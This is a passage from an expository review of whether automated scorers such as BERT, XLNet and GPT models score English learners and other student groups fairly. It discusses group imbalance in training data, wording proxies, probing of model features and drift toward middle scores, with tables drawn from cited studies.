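Modern scorers such as BERT are much more flexible than a regression with one feature, so a single model can probably fit both ways of writing. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) tested how networks handle rare groups on two image tasks and one language task. It defined each group by a correct label combined with another attribute, much like "top score" combined with "English learner".

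In the Waterbirds task, a network distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds in pictures where the background usually matches the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. In CelebA, the network identifies hair colour, and the smallest group is blond men, with 1,387 of 162,770 images. In MultiNLI, a language task, BERT classifies whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Pairs with negative words such as "never" are usually contradictions. The smallest group, with 1,521 of 206,175 examples, consists of pairs where one sentence follows from the other despite a negative word.

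The table gives the results of average-loss training as percentages of correct answers. "Worst group" means the group with the lowest accuracy.

| Task | Training method | Worst group, training data | Worst group, test data | All groups, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Standard | 100.0 | 60.0 | 97.3 |
| Waterbirds | Strong penalty | 35.7 | 21.3 | 95.7 |
| Waterbirds | Early stopping | 7.1 | 6.7 | 93.8 |
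| CelebA | Standard | 99.9 | 41.1 | 94.8 |
| CelebA | Strong penalty | 40.4 | 37.8 | 95.8 |
| CelebA | Early stopping | 14.2 | 25.0 | 94.6 |
| MultiNLI | Standard | 99.9 | 65.7 | 82.5 |
| MultiNLI | Early stopping | 78.6 | 66.0 | 82.8 |

With standard training, the networks fit almost every training example in every group without a trade-off between groups, but they still did badly on new examples from the worst group. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the networks could no longer fit all the training examples, and minimizing average loss reduced accuracy on the worst group even in the training data. Overall test accuracy hardly changed in either case.

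A limited model compromises between the groups in a way that mostly hurts the smaller one. A flexible model can avoid the compromise, but it may memorize the smaller group's few examples without learning a rule that works for new ones. Training accuracy would reveal the problem in the limited model but not in the flexible one.

These tasks are severe tests because each has an attribute that points to the wrong answer for the rare group. Separate measurements would be needed to show whether a student's way of writing misleads a scorer as much. The language task is the closest to automated scoring because it uses BERT, and its worst group was 17 points below average, compared with 54 points in CelebA.

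### Many responses but almost none at the top score

Few English learners earn top scores, so even a sample with plenty of their responses may include very few with the top score. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the training sample had about 1,400 responses per question, around 210 of them from English learners. That would be enough to estimate a single correction for the whole group quite precisely. But only about 5 to 26 of the English learners' responses had the top score, depending on the question, and the model trains on these same few on every pass through the data.

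How much this matters depends on whether the model can apply what it learns from weaker answers to strong ones. In the regression with a style marker, B's correction is the same at every level of quality, so 200 weak answers from B would teach the model how to treat B's strong answers, even if the sample had no strong ones. But strong answers may have features of their own. An English learner who understands a mechanism might explain it with long, unusual phrases that don't appear in weaker answers. If only B's top-scoring responses show how to score such phrases, five of them give a standard error of 0.22, about six times the 0.035 from 200.

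Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, study the extreme case, in which a combination is completely missing from the training data. They use Waterbirds without any waterbirds on land. A classifier that predicts the bird and the background together gives that combination a probability of zero after ordinary training. They prove that a different method can recover it if each attribute has its own separate effect on the input, because the missing combination can then be assembled from the others:

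waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

The equivalent for an essay or short answer would be:

strong answer by an English learner = weak answer by an English learner − weak answer by another student + strong answer by another student

This works only if content and wording affect a response separately, which they would not if stronger English learners also wrote in a different style from weaker ones. An ordinary scorer also predicts only the score, not the student's group, so the zero probability doesn't carry over directly. Its score for a kind of answer missing from its training data depends on how it extrapolates from the other kinds.

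Two further results apply to scores that are rare among all students. Francazi, Baity-Jesi and Lucchi (2022), in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Learning Dynamics under Class Imbalance*, trained a network on two classes with a size ratio of 60 to 1. At first it learned only the common class, and its performance on the rare class got worse. A training step reduces the rare class's loss only if:

1 + C × cos(α) > 0

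Here C is the length of the common class's gradient divided by the length of the rare class's, and α is the angle between the two gradients. Early in training, C is roughly the ratio of the class sizes. With a ratio of 60, a step that helps the common class harms the rare one even when the gradients are only 91 degrees apart. The network learns the rare class later, once the common class's gradient is small.

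Longer training may not fully remove the disadvantage. In *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, Fang, He and colleagues (2021) analysed a simplified mathematical model of networks after long training and found that imbalance limits how well the networks can do on rare classes. They called this effect "Minority Collapse" and then confirmed it in experiments.

A top score that is rare only among English learners is somewhat less of a problem than a score that is rare among all students. Other students usually supply plenty of top-scoring responses, so the model can learn what earns a 2. But it may learn to recognize such answers only when they are written the way those students write.

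### What more data can and cannot fix

In *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018) divide a group's expected error into bias, variance and noise. Bias, in the statistical sense, is the difference between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of models trained on many different samples. Variance is the error that comes from differences between those samples. Noise is the error that even the best possible predictor would make with the available features.

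In the regression with one feature, B's average error of 0.83 is bias, and collecting more data in the same proportions does not change it. Once the style marker is added, the uncertainty about B's correction is variance, and more responses from B reduce it. Disagreement with noisy human scores is noise. If one group's answers are harder to score from the available features, more responses will not help, but better features might. Chen and colleagues prove that when noise differs between groups, no model can have equal errors in both without extra information or additional bias or variance.

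To estimate how much more data would help, researchers train on samples of increasing size and fit a curve to each group's error. The error usually falls quickly and then levels off at a floor made up of bias and noise. These are hard to separate because, as *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out, both are defined relative to the best possible classifier, which researchers usually don't have. Chen and colleagues note that researchers can still compare two models on the same data, because the noise is the same for both and cancels out.

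Rolf and colleagues extend this kind of curve to separate a group's own count from the size of the whole sample:

group's error ≈ a ÷ (group's count)^p + b ÷ (total count)^q + floor

The numbers a, b, p and q come from fitting the formula to experiments (p is an exponent here, not B's share). If a is zero, the group's own count has no effect, and other people's data are as useful as the group's own. If b is zero, only the group's own data help.

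Suppose that the groups are equally hard to learn and that p is 1, as in the regression with separate intercepts. The formula then implies that error over the whole population is lowest when each group's share of the training sample is proportional to the square root of its population share. English learners make up 14.2% of students, so their best share of the training sample is about 29%. Even a developer who cared only about overall accuracy would therefore want to include about twice as many English learners as a random sample contains.

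In the one-feature regression, by contrast, raising B's share increased the overall error. The formula gives a different result because it keeps each group's floor fixed, which assumes the model could fit both groups given enough data. When a model has to compromise between the groups, their floors change with the mix. Adding English learners therefore improves overall accuracy when the scorer has too few examples, but may reduce it when the scorer cannot tell the groups' writing apart.

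Rolf and colleagues fitted the formula to five datasets. In a task using pictures of animals and vehicles, almost all of the improvement came from a group's own count. The task closest to scoring was predicting a reader's rating from the text of a book review, with history and fantasy as the groups. The total count mattered more in that task. According to the fitted exponents for history, doubling the number of history reviews would shrink the formula's first term by 5%, while doubling the total would shrink the second term by 23%.

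These estimates are unstable. In another experiment, the researchers used a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews to recommend a mix of genres for 40,000 new ones. Over ten repetitions with different pilot samples, the recommended share for one genre ranged from almost 0% to 82%. The formula helps explain why count and share can both matter, but a testing company could not rely on a small pilot study to decide how many English learners to recruit.

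### When the larger group does no harm

If the same rule connects responses to scores in both groups and the model can represent it, the larger group's data help the smaller one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) proves that under these conditions ordinary unweighted training is the best method up to a constant factor, even if the people the model is used on differ greatly from those in the sample. If the model cannot represent the true rule, the guarantee no longer holds, and weighting the responses can be better.

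Even the best method may be inaccurate for a small group. The error in the theorem grows with the ratio of the information about each model setting in a typical target response to that in a typical training response. If only B's responses are informative about some setting, and B's share of the training responses is p, that ratio is 1/p. Dividing by the sample size n gives 1/(pn), or one over the number of B's responses, as in the regression with a style marker.

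Ge and colleagues suggest that large modern models come close to meeting the conditions because they can represent almost any rule. But the guarantee also requires a sample that is large relative to the number of settings. BERT has about 110 million settings, while Wang and colleagues' samples had 1,400 responses. The theorem therefore does not show that a BERT scorer trained on a sample of that size will treat a small group well.

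A group's share can also be irrelevant because the groups do not differ in any way that matters to the task. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, illustrate this with a network that classifies handwritten digits as even or odd. Half the digits were red and half green. Leaving one colour out of the final stage of training had almost no effect on accuracy for that colour. When the researchers instead left out the digits under 5 or those over 5, accuracy on the missing digits dropped sharply, because learning to recognise a 7 does little to help the network recognise a 2.

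The researchers then varied one group's share of the final training data from 0% to 100%, with the total held constant, for chest X-rays, skin images and online comments. Many groups did not benefit from a larger share. The X-ray model was equally accurate for older patients whether or not its final training data included any. But the skin model was nearly 10% less accurate on images from one source if it had not trained on that source. Scarcity in the earlier training data, poor initial accuracy and an uneven mix of labels are common explanations, but none of them predicted which groups would be sensitive to their share of the data.

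A better predictor was how differently the network represented the two groups' examples when they had the same correct label. The researchers measured this with the total variation distance, which is 0 if the two sets of representations have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap at all. They prove that if the distance is at most ε and only the final layer changes, then for two models trained on different mixes:

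change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy changes by 1 percentage point, no group's accuracy can change by more than 7 points. When the researchers trained a network to represent the groups more similarly, the distance between the groups' representations fell by about 13%, and the effect of a group's share of the training data on accuracy disappeared. This supports a causal link, although accuracy had originally differed by only about 1 percentage point between a share of 0% and a share of 100%.

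The theorem sets an upper limit, so a large distance does not prove that a group's share of the training data will matter. A small distance would show that its effect on accuracy must be small, but the distance was not small for BERT's representations of the California answers. Wang and colleagues could use them to distinguish English learners' answers from other students' at the same score well enough to imply a distance (ε) of at least 0.36. At that distance, the limit would allow a group's accuracy to change by more than 70 percentage points.

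## When a group's way of writing stands in for quality

An automated scorer can score English learners' answers inaccurately even if it has no data on who is an English learner. This can happen when it relies on wording that is associated with high scores among the students who wrote most of its training sample.

Feser and Tschisgale (2026), in *AI-based scoring systematically underestimates conceptual understanding of linguistically weak students' explanations*, used a physics question that shows how this can happen. An astronaut shouts in space, but a colleague hears nothing until the two press their helmets together, and students must explain both facts. A complete explanation is that space has no air to carry sound, while touching helmets pass the vibrations on. These two invented answers both contain it:

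- There is no medium in space for sound waves to travel through. When the helmets touch, vibrations pass through the solid material.
- In the space is not air, so the shout cannot go. Then helmet push on helmet and the shaking goes inside the other one.

Suppose that among students who are not English learners, 80% of top-scoring answers contain the word "vibrations", compared with 10% of weaker answers. If a quarter of all answers earn the top score, an answer without the word has only a 7% chance of earning it. Among English learners, perhaps only 30% of top-scoring answers contain the word, because many of these students write "shaking" instead. If nothing else differed, an English learner's answer without the word would have a 21% chance of deserving the top score. A scorer that learned its rule from the larger group of other students would treat the missing word in an English learner's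 answer as much stronger evidence of a weak answer than it is.

Researchers use the term "proxy" for a feature that goes along with quality in the training sample although the scoring guide does not ask for it. Spelling, sentence structure and length can become proxies. *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?* (Walsh and Ivan, 2026) cites an experiment in which an essay scorer raised its scores by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when the text of each essay appeared twice. A scorer's reliance on proxies is harder to correct when the sample includes few English learners, because fewer training responses then show a mismatch between the proxy and quality.

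### Three claims that need different evidence

Wang and colleagues suspect that scorers learn to treat the phrasing of high-scoring majority students as a sign of proficiency. Evidence that student groups write differently is not enough to show this.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The text reveals the student's group | A separate classifier can predict the group from the responses |
| The scorer's internal features carry the group | A simple classifier can predict the group from the features of the trained scorer |
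| The scorer uses this information | The score moves when the information changes and everything else stays the same |

The internal features, or hidden state, are the list of numbers that the scorer's final layer turns into a score. Suppose there are only two, one for how much correct science an answer contains and one for how closely its phrasing resembles an English learner's. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on these features, could identify English learners from the phrasing number. But if the final layer gives that number a weight of zero, phrasing has no effect on the score. A probe can therefore detect information that the scorer doesn't use, which *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes as a main limitation of the method. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) found that a probe could easily read some properties from a language model's features even though the model's predictions did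 not depend on them.

A scorer can also be unfair when a probe finds almost no information about a writer's group. In the helmet example, 27.5% of other students' answers contain "vibrations". If English learners earned top scores as often as other students, 15% of their answers would contain it. The word alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an English learner wrote an answer, but a scorer that relied on it would still give many of the English learners' best answers too little credit.

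One way to test whether a scorer uses information about a writer's group is to remove that information from the features and score the answers again. *LEACE* (2023) provides a formula that prevents any linear classifier from detecting a chosen property while changing the features as little as possible. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that such tests assume the removal takes out only the target property. This is a serious problem for scoring, because if no linear classifier can separate two groups, their average features must be equal. A linear final layer will then give both groups the same average score even if one group's answers really are weaker, so the score gap would close whether or not the scorer had been unfair. Using only answers with the same human score would reduce the problem. The alternative is to edit the answers instead of the features, changing the phrasing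 but not the content.

### How much the text and the features reveal

On five California questions, Wang and colleagues found that a linear classifier could use BERT's features to distinguish English learners' responses from other students' responses with the same score. The area under the ROC curve (AUC) was between 0.794 and 0.830. This is the probability that the classifier rates a random English learner's response as more typical of English learners than a random response by another student, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The groups' responses clearly differ in some way, but Wang and colleagues do not specify whether BERT had already been trained to score when they extracted the features, so the result is weaker evidence about the scorer.

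Kwako and Ormerod (2024), in *Can Language Models Guess Your Identity?*, tested whether a trained essay scorer holds information about who wrote an essay. They used a public collection of 25,488 persuasive essays on 15 topics by US students in grades 6 to 12, and fine-tuned XLNet, a language model that can take in longer texts than BERT, to score them. They then froze the network, replaced its final layer and trained the new layer to predict students' gender, race, English learner status, economic disadvantage or disability. They measured the accuracy of these predictions with kappa, which, like QWK, is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was below 0.4 for every group on nearly every topic, and often below 0.2. The exception was a topic about distance learning, where kappa for English learners was 0.75. A separate XLNet model trained only to recognise English learners did hardly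 any better on that topic (0.77).

These results may look much weaker than those from the California test partly because kappa depends heavily on how rare a group is. If a probe's outputs for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.81 corresponds to a kappa of about 0.26 when English learners write 14% of the responses. When they write 9%, about their share of the essay collection, the same AUC corresponds to a kappa of about 0.15. On some topics kappa was exactly 0, which is what a classifier gets if it never predicts the rare group.

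Kwako and Ormerod also did not control for essay quality. A scorer's features must contain information about quality, and English learners' essays averaged 2.69 out of 6, compared with 3.35 for other students. A probe can therefore predict a student's group partly from how good the essay is. Comparing responses with the same score, as Wang and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

### Do scoring errors follow the group?

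XLNet's scores agreed closely with the human raters' scores overall, with a QWK of 0.864. But among essays with the same human score, it scored girls 0.06 standard deviations higher than boys and Black students 0.07 lower than White students, and both differences were statistically significant. It also scored English learners 0.10 lower than other students, but this difference was not significant.

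Kwako and Ormerod acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the scorer used the group information in its features. Their results by topic do not suggest a simple link between how well the probe recognised English learners and how much lower they scored. English learners scored 0.28 lower on the distance learning topic, where the probe recognised them best, but 0.33 lower on a topic about a supposed face on Mars, where the probe did no better than chance (kappa of 0). Neither difference was significant on its own.

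Rater error is another possible explanation, as it was in the speech study, because among essays with the same human score, those from the lower-scoring group tend to be truly weaker. Two raters of these essays agreed with a QWK of 0.745. If the final human score is about as reliable as an average of two ratings, the groups' essays with the same score still differ in true quality by roughly 15% of the difference between the groups' average human scores. The last column of the table applies that percentage, assuming that scores have a standard deviation of one point.

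| Comparison | Human average (points) | Essay length (words) | XLNet at the same human score (SDs) | Expected from rater error (SDs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Girls − boys | +0.23 | +28 | +0.06 | +0.03 |
| Black − White | −0.30 | −34 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Hispanic − White | −0.34 | −29 | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Asian − White | −0.05 | +77 | +0.07 | −0.01 |
| Economically disadvantaged − others | −0.67 | −79 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
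| English learners − others | −0.66 | −47 | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Students with disabilities − others | −0.61 | −56 | −0.07 | −0.09 |

Rater error could account for the whole difference for English learners and about half of it for girls and for Black students. It cannot explain the result for Asian students. Human raters gave them a slightly lower average score than White students, but XLNet scored them higher, and they wrote 77 more words per essay. In all seven comparisons, the scorer favoured the group with the longer essays. This pattern would fit a scorer that gives too much credit for length, but seven overlapping comparisons of averages are weak evidence.

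Yang, Raković and colleagues (2025), in *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias*, tested a prompted model, GPT-4o, on six topics from the same collection. In separate sessions, they asked it to guess each student's gender, guess whether the student was a native English speaker, and score the essay. It made a guess about gender for only 8% of students, and was right about 92% of those. It almost always made a guess about language background, and was right 82% of the time on average.

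But most of the students were native speakers. On five of the six topics, always answering "native" would have been right 93% to 97% of the time, while GPT-4o was right 75% to 87%. GPT-4o did better than this rule only on the distance learning topic (86% against 75%), where non-native speakers wrote a quarter of the essays. Their larger share may also partly explain why XLNet's features identified English learners so well on that topic.

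GPT-4o's scoring errors were related to its guesses about students' language backgrounds. Among students whose background it guessed correctly, language background explained 9.3% of the variation in scoring errors at the same human score, but it had no significant effect among the others. In a regression on all six topics, a correct guess was associated with 0.34 points more error for non-native speakers and 0.16 points less for native speakers. Yang and colleagues interpret this as larger errors for students whom GPT-4o recognised as non-native. However, some of the average errors in their regressions are negative, so the errors must be signed, and they do not define whether a negative error means a score that is too low or too high. It is therefore unclear whether GPT-4o scored these students more harshly or more generously.

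The association also does not show that recognising a student as a non-native speaker caused the scoring error. The essays GPT-4o recognised probably contained more unusual English than those it missed, which could itself make them harder to score. Two-thirds of the non-native speakers' essays were about distance learning, so the overall result depends heavily on that topic.

Ch'ng and Chua (2026), in *Demographic Metadata as Construct-Irrelevant Noise in DistilBERT-Based Automated Essay Scoring*, trained two scorers on a collection of about 24,000 essays using DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. One received only the essay and its question. The other also received labels for the student's gender, race, English learner status, economic disadvantage and disability. Adding the labels reduced QWK from 0.727 to 0.656, and the number of group comparisons showing no significant difference in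 errors fell from 15 out of 19 to 12.

The labels did not lower disadvantaged students' scores, though. English learners' average rose from 2.65 to 2.82 (the human average was 2.51), and other students' average rose from 3.14 to 3.27 (the human average was 3.03). The gap between the groups therefore shrank from 0.49 to 0.45 points, compared with 0.52 in the human scores. The lower accuracy alone could have narrowed the gap, as it did for the blind speech scorer. Because the researchers supplied the labels, the experiment cannot show what a scorer infers from the text. Changing only the label on the same essay, as Hardy did once with ChatGPT, would test more directly whether the score depends on the label.

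### Changing the wording of the same answer

For *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote correct answers to 60 questions in mathematics, programming and essay writing. They then rewrote each answer three times, once with grammatical errors, once in informal language and once in phrasing typical of non-native speakers. They asked two language models, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5, to grade only the content on a scale from 1 to 10 and told them not to penalise style.

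Non-native phrasing still lowered essay scores by 1.35 points with Llama and 0.90 with Qwen. Informal language lowered them more (1.90 and 1.20), and grammatical errors lowered them less (0.60 and 0.30). Scores in mathematics and programming hardly changed, perhaps because the models could check whether an answer was right regardless of its wording. The experiment used only 20 questions per subject and no answers by real students. Rewriting an argument in slang may also make it less forceful or precise, so the content of the essays may have changed slightly.

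Walsh and Ivan found much smaller effects in a system built on GPT-5-series models. It scores short responses about how a student would handle a situation, such as a conflict between the leaders of a group project. The language models assess each response for relevant behaviours, such as suggesting a way to resolve the conflict, and a regression turns the results into a score from 1 to 5. Randomly altering 30% of the characters in 545 responses lowered the average score only from 3.11 to 2.98. Restating the scenario at the end of a response made the text 77% longer but left the average almost unchanged, and duplicating the whole response lowered it to 2.82.

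When Walsh and Ivan used a language model to rewrite the responses at different reading levels, average scores rose only slightly, from 2.89 for the simplest version to 3.22 for the most complex. The simplest version was also about 12 words shorter than the originals, so it may have lost some content. Simple English also differs from the English that learners write, and both researchers work for the company that runs the test. Still, the results suggest that surface wording can have little effect on automated scores when developers define the relevant evidence in advance. The study does not separate the effect of that design from the effect of using newer language models.

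Feser and Tschisgale studied natural differences in wording, using 116 answers that ninth graders in Germany gave to the helmet question. An expert rated the physics in each answer from 0 to 2 and separately rated its vocabulary and sentence structure from 0 to 4, ignoring spelling. The researchers then compared 11 scorers. Nine were classifiers they trained on the answers, and two were prompted GPT models.

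Among answers with the same physics rating, the odds that the machine score was too low were 1.3 to 3.9 times as high for each one-point drop in language quality. The effect went in the same direction for all 11 scorers but was significant for only five, including GPT-4.1, even though it had been instructed to disregard language. All 11 scored the same 116 answers, so their agreement is weaker evidence than 11 separate studies would be. Earlier studies that Feser and Tschisgale review found that spelling mistakes had little effect on trained scorers' content scores, so vocabulary and sentence structure may matter more than spelling.

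### Can content be separated from style?

Wang and colleagues build synthetic training responses on the assumption that an answer's content and style are separate. They argue that answers with the same score should have similar content and that any remaining differences in content should average out over many responses, so whatever still distinguishes the groups must be style.

But only random differences average out. In the helmet question, a student can earn the middle score by explaining either that there is no sound without air or that sound travels through the helmets. If English learners tended to give one half and other students the other, a classifier could separate the groups at that score by content alone. The assumption is more plausible at the top score, where every answer has to include both halves.

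Even in a short science answer, it can be impossible to tell poor understanding from poor expression. The scoring guide's examples of the lowest category include the answer "Because these helmets come so close together" (translated from German). The student may have believed that distance was what mattered, or may have known that contact carries the vibrations but lacked the words to say so. Feser and Tschisgale argue that any assessor, human or machine, can only infer understanding from language and may therefore come to treat language quality as evidence of understanding. If their own expert did so to some extent, the study would underestimate the bias in the machine scores.

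It is doubtful that style can be separated from quality in essays, where the quality of the language usually counts. A scorer that marks down unclear sentences may be measuring quality, while one that rewards length alone is probably relying on a proxy. *Content vs. Form* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite essays while keeping their content fixed, to estimate how much of the score gap between students from richer and poorer backgrounds comes from form. It does not treat the estimate as causal. *Style over Substance?* (2026) uses a similar method to test whether language models review research papers differently when the style changes. It checks that the rewriting preserved the content, since papers that naturally differ in style also tend to differ in content and quality. Even a rewrite that changes only the style can show that style affects a score, but not whether it should. Wang and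 colleagues accept that their separation may fail where language is part of what is being assessed.

A language test measures how a student uses language, so researchers need a separate measure of proficiency to judge whether a scorer is unfair. *Does BERT Exacerbate Gender or L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment?* (Kwako, Wan and colleagues, 2023) used reading, writing and listening results to study a speaking test taken by English learners in US schools. It compared students who had similar results in those three areas but different first languages. In grades 9 to 12, human speaking scores for nine language groups differed from those of Spanish speakers by an average of 0.196 standard deviations. BERT increased this average difference by only 0.025.

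Some of the 0.196 may reflect real differences in skill, since a student can speak English better or worse than they read and write it. Kwako's (2023) dissertation on the same test, *Mitigating Gender and L1 Biases in Automated English Speaking Assessment*, showed that two training methods could reduce such differences in human and machine scores, but that both had limitations when the source of the difference was unknown. A developer who removes a group difference without knowing its source might also remove part of the skill that the test is meant to measure.

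## Uneven score levels and biased human scores

An automated scoring model can score a group inaccurately even when its training sample contains many of that group's responses. One reason is that groups often differ in how many of their answers earn high scores, and a model tends to assign common scores when its predictions are uncertain. Another is that the raters who supplied the training scores may have been too harsh on one group. More responses from the group may not help in either case, so developers need to identify the cause before they pay for new data.

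### How a low-scoring group can gain

Suppose 1,000 students, 500 each in groups A and B, answer a question that raters mark right or wrong. Raters mark 80% of A's answers and 40% of B's correct, for 600 correct answers in all. In both groups, a fifth of the correct answers and a fifth of the incorrect ones are so unclear that the scorer cannot distinguish them. Of these unclear answers, 120 are correct and 80 are incorrect, so the scorer makes the fewest mistakes by marking them all correct. As a result, it marks 20 incorrect answers from group A and 60 from group B as correct.

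| | A marked correct | B marked correct | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 80% | 40% | 40 |
| Scorer that cannot tell the groups apart | 84% | 52% | 32 |
| Scorer that can tell the groups apart | 84% | 32% | 52 |

The groups are the same size, and the scorer in the middle row marks the same proportion of each group's incorrect answers as correct. B gains more only because it gave more incorrect answers. On a harder question, where 60% of A's answers and 20% of B's are correct, most unclear answers are incorrect and the scorer marks them all wrong. A's score then falls to 48% and B's to 16%. Both groups lose marks, but the gap again narrows to 32 points.

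Bengs, Brefeld and colleagues (2025), in *Joint Item Response Models for Manual and Automatic Scores*, give a general formula:

machine's share correct = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × human share correct

On a right-or-wrong question, the false-positive rate (FP) is the proportion of incorrect answers that the machine marks correct, and the false-negative rate (FN) is the proportion of correct answers that it marks incorrect. If both rates are the same in two groups, the gap between the groups' average machine scores equals the gap between their average human scores multiplied by (1 − FP − FN). Equal error rates can therefore only narrow the gap, unless the scorer is worse than guessing, so they do not explain a gap that is wider in the machine scores.

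In the bottom row of the table, 80 of A's 100 unclear answers are correct, compared with 40 of B's 100. If the wording reveals which group a student belongs to, the scorer can mark A's unclear answers right and B's wrong. Its mistakes then fall from 80 to 60, so training that minimises average loss would favour this rule, even though it marks all 40 of B's correct but unclear answers wrong. This can happen even when the groups are the same size. It could happen on the California test, where BERT's features distinguished English learners' answers from other students' answers with the same score.

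### Over-scoring in the PISA tests

Andersen and colleagues (2025) studied automated scoring of 38,722 German responses from PISA 2015, an international test of 15-year-olds. They found no difference between girls and boys, but students who mainly speak a foreign language at home received higher scores from the machine than from human raters. The automated scorers recognised incorrect answers less often than correct ones, which benefits any group that gives more incorrect answers.

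If scarcity were the only factor, we would expect the opposite result, since these students are a minority and may phrase things in less familiar ways. The scorer may still penalize unfamiliar phrasing, because the gain on incorrect answers could hide that penalty. Comparing how often the scorer marks correct answers wrong in each group would help separate the two effects.

Bengs and colleagues compared two scorers on eight reading questions from the German PISA 2012 test, each with about 4,200 responses. One scorer clusters answers by meaning, and the other is a fine-tuned network called ELECTRA. False-positive rates ranged from 1.7% to 49.0% and false-negative rates from 0.1% to 43.0%, depending on the question and the scorer. On one question, ELECTRA marked 41.9% of correct answers wrong and accepted 1.7% of incorrect ones. If those rates applied equally to two groups, the gap between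 the groups' machine scores would be 56% of the gap between their human scores, and both groups would probably lose marks. Another set of questions could therefore produce under-scoring instead of the over-scoring that Andersen and colleagues found.

The false-positive rate also differed between strong and weak readers on seven of the eight questions. On one question that Bengs and colleagues examined closely, ELECTRA was more likely to accept strong readers' incorrect answers and less likely to reject their correct ones. Strong readers' wrong answers may often be near misses. If so, a low-scoring group would receive lower machine scores than other students *with the same human score*, even from a scorer unaffected by how they write.

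Developers can correct for known scoring error rates when they combine a student's answer scores into an estimate of ability. In simulations with too many false positives, ignoring the errors inflated the estimates by about 0.3 standard deviations. The correction removed most of this inflation but made individual estimates less precise when a test had few questions. Because it uses the same error rates for every group, it can offset a drift towards common scores but not a tendency to mis-score answers because of one group's phrasing.

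### Essay scores that crowd into the middle

On a longer scale, the common scores are usually in the middle, so drift toward them raises the scores of weak essays and lowers those of strong ones. *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring* (2026) tested Gemma, a prompted open-weight model, on 12,100 essays from the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. Gemma put 60.1% of the essays in the medium band, compared with 54.3% in the official scores. It moved 42.3% of low-band essays up and 27.0% of high-band essays down, nearly always by one band.

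These rates are enough to produce large differences between groups. The reported percentages imply that Gemma also moved about 11% of medium essays up and 4% down. In a hypothetical example, one language group has 30% of its essays in the low band, 60% in the medium and 10% in the high, while another has 5%, 45% and 50%. If Gemma made mistakes at the same rates in both groups, the weaker group would gain 0.14 bands on average and the stronger group would lose 0.08. The gap between them would shrink by a third, from 0.65 bands to 0.43, even with no bias towards a particular first language.

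Clustering in the middle is common among prompted models, so it does not require an unbalanced set of graded essays. *MADRAG* (2026) tried to reduce it in essays that at least one rater had given the lowest or highest possible score. Retrieval, which looks up relevant material and adds it to the model's instructions, brought the scores closer to those extremes. Debate among several model graders helped much less without retrieval. In *Culturally and linguistically "Blind" or Biased?*, a small study of multilingual children's scientific drawings, an image-recognition network also favoured mid-range scores, while teachers used more of the scale.

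Predicted scores can also shift upward because a scorer is lenient with everyone. Ch'ng and Chua's text-only essay scorer raised English learners' scores by 0.14 points and other students' by 0.11. Because these increases are similar, the scorer was mostly lenient, although Ch'ng and Chua suggest that it raised lower-scoring groups because it pulled predictions towards the overall average.

A common remedy for drift is to stretch the machine scores until they have the same average and spread as the human scores. Algebra by Johnson and McCaffrey shows when this works. If the scorer treats equally good responses from different groups alike, then after stretching:

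machine gap ÷ true gap = (correlation of machine scores with true scores) ÷ (correlation of human scores with true scores)

Stretching the machine's scores gives the correct gap between groups only if the machine and a human rater are equally accurate. If the rater's correlation is 0.8, a machine with a correlation of 0.7 still understates the gap by an eighth after stretching, while a machine with a correlation of 0.9 overstates it by an eighth, which disadvantages the lower-scoring group.

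### Poor agreement on partly correct answers

Scorers sometimes do worst in the middle of the scale rather than at the ends. Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues (2026), in *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring*, found the largest disagreements on partly correct answers. Israeli high-school students explained in Hebrew how smoking and anaemia make exercise harder. An expert checked each answer against ten yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it mentioned a change in energy production. The researchers counted the criteria on which another scorer disagreed with the expert.

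They tested a second human expert, a set of BERT classifiers fine-tuned on answers from 669 students, and several prompted models given between two and ten graded examples per criterion. The table shows the average number of disagreements on the smoking question for answers that met none, five or all ten of the criteria. The last column gives the average of the figures for none and ten, which is the number to expect at five criteria if a scorer's error rates were the same for all answers.

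| Scorer | None met | Five met | Ten met | Expected at five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human expert | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 0.09 | 1.12 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2, ten examples | 1.10 | 2.70 | 0.09 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, ten examples | 0.60 | 2.40 | 0.18 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o, two examples | 0.80 | 3.50 | 0.09 | 0.45 |

The machines had far more disagreements than expected in the middle of the score range, so partly correct answers were harder for them to score. The human expert had little trouble with the same answers, which means the scoring guide was not simply too vague to apply.

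A holistic essay scorer can give a middle score when its prediction is uncertain, which makes scores for the best and worst essays less accurate. The models in this study instead made ten separate yes-or-no judgements, with no middle option. Which students get the least accurate scores therefore depends partly on the scoring format. These models would be less accurate for a group with many students who half understand the topic, even if they had trained on plenty of that group's answers. But Gurin Schleifer and colleagues did not examine whether the wrong scores were too high or too low, so the results do not show whether such a group would gain or lose.

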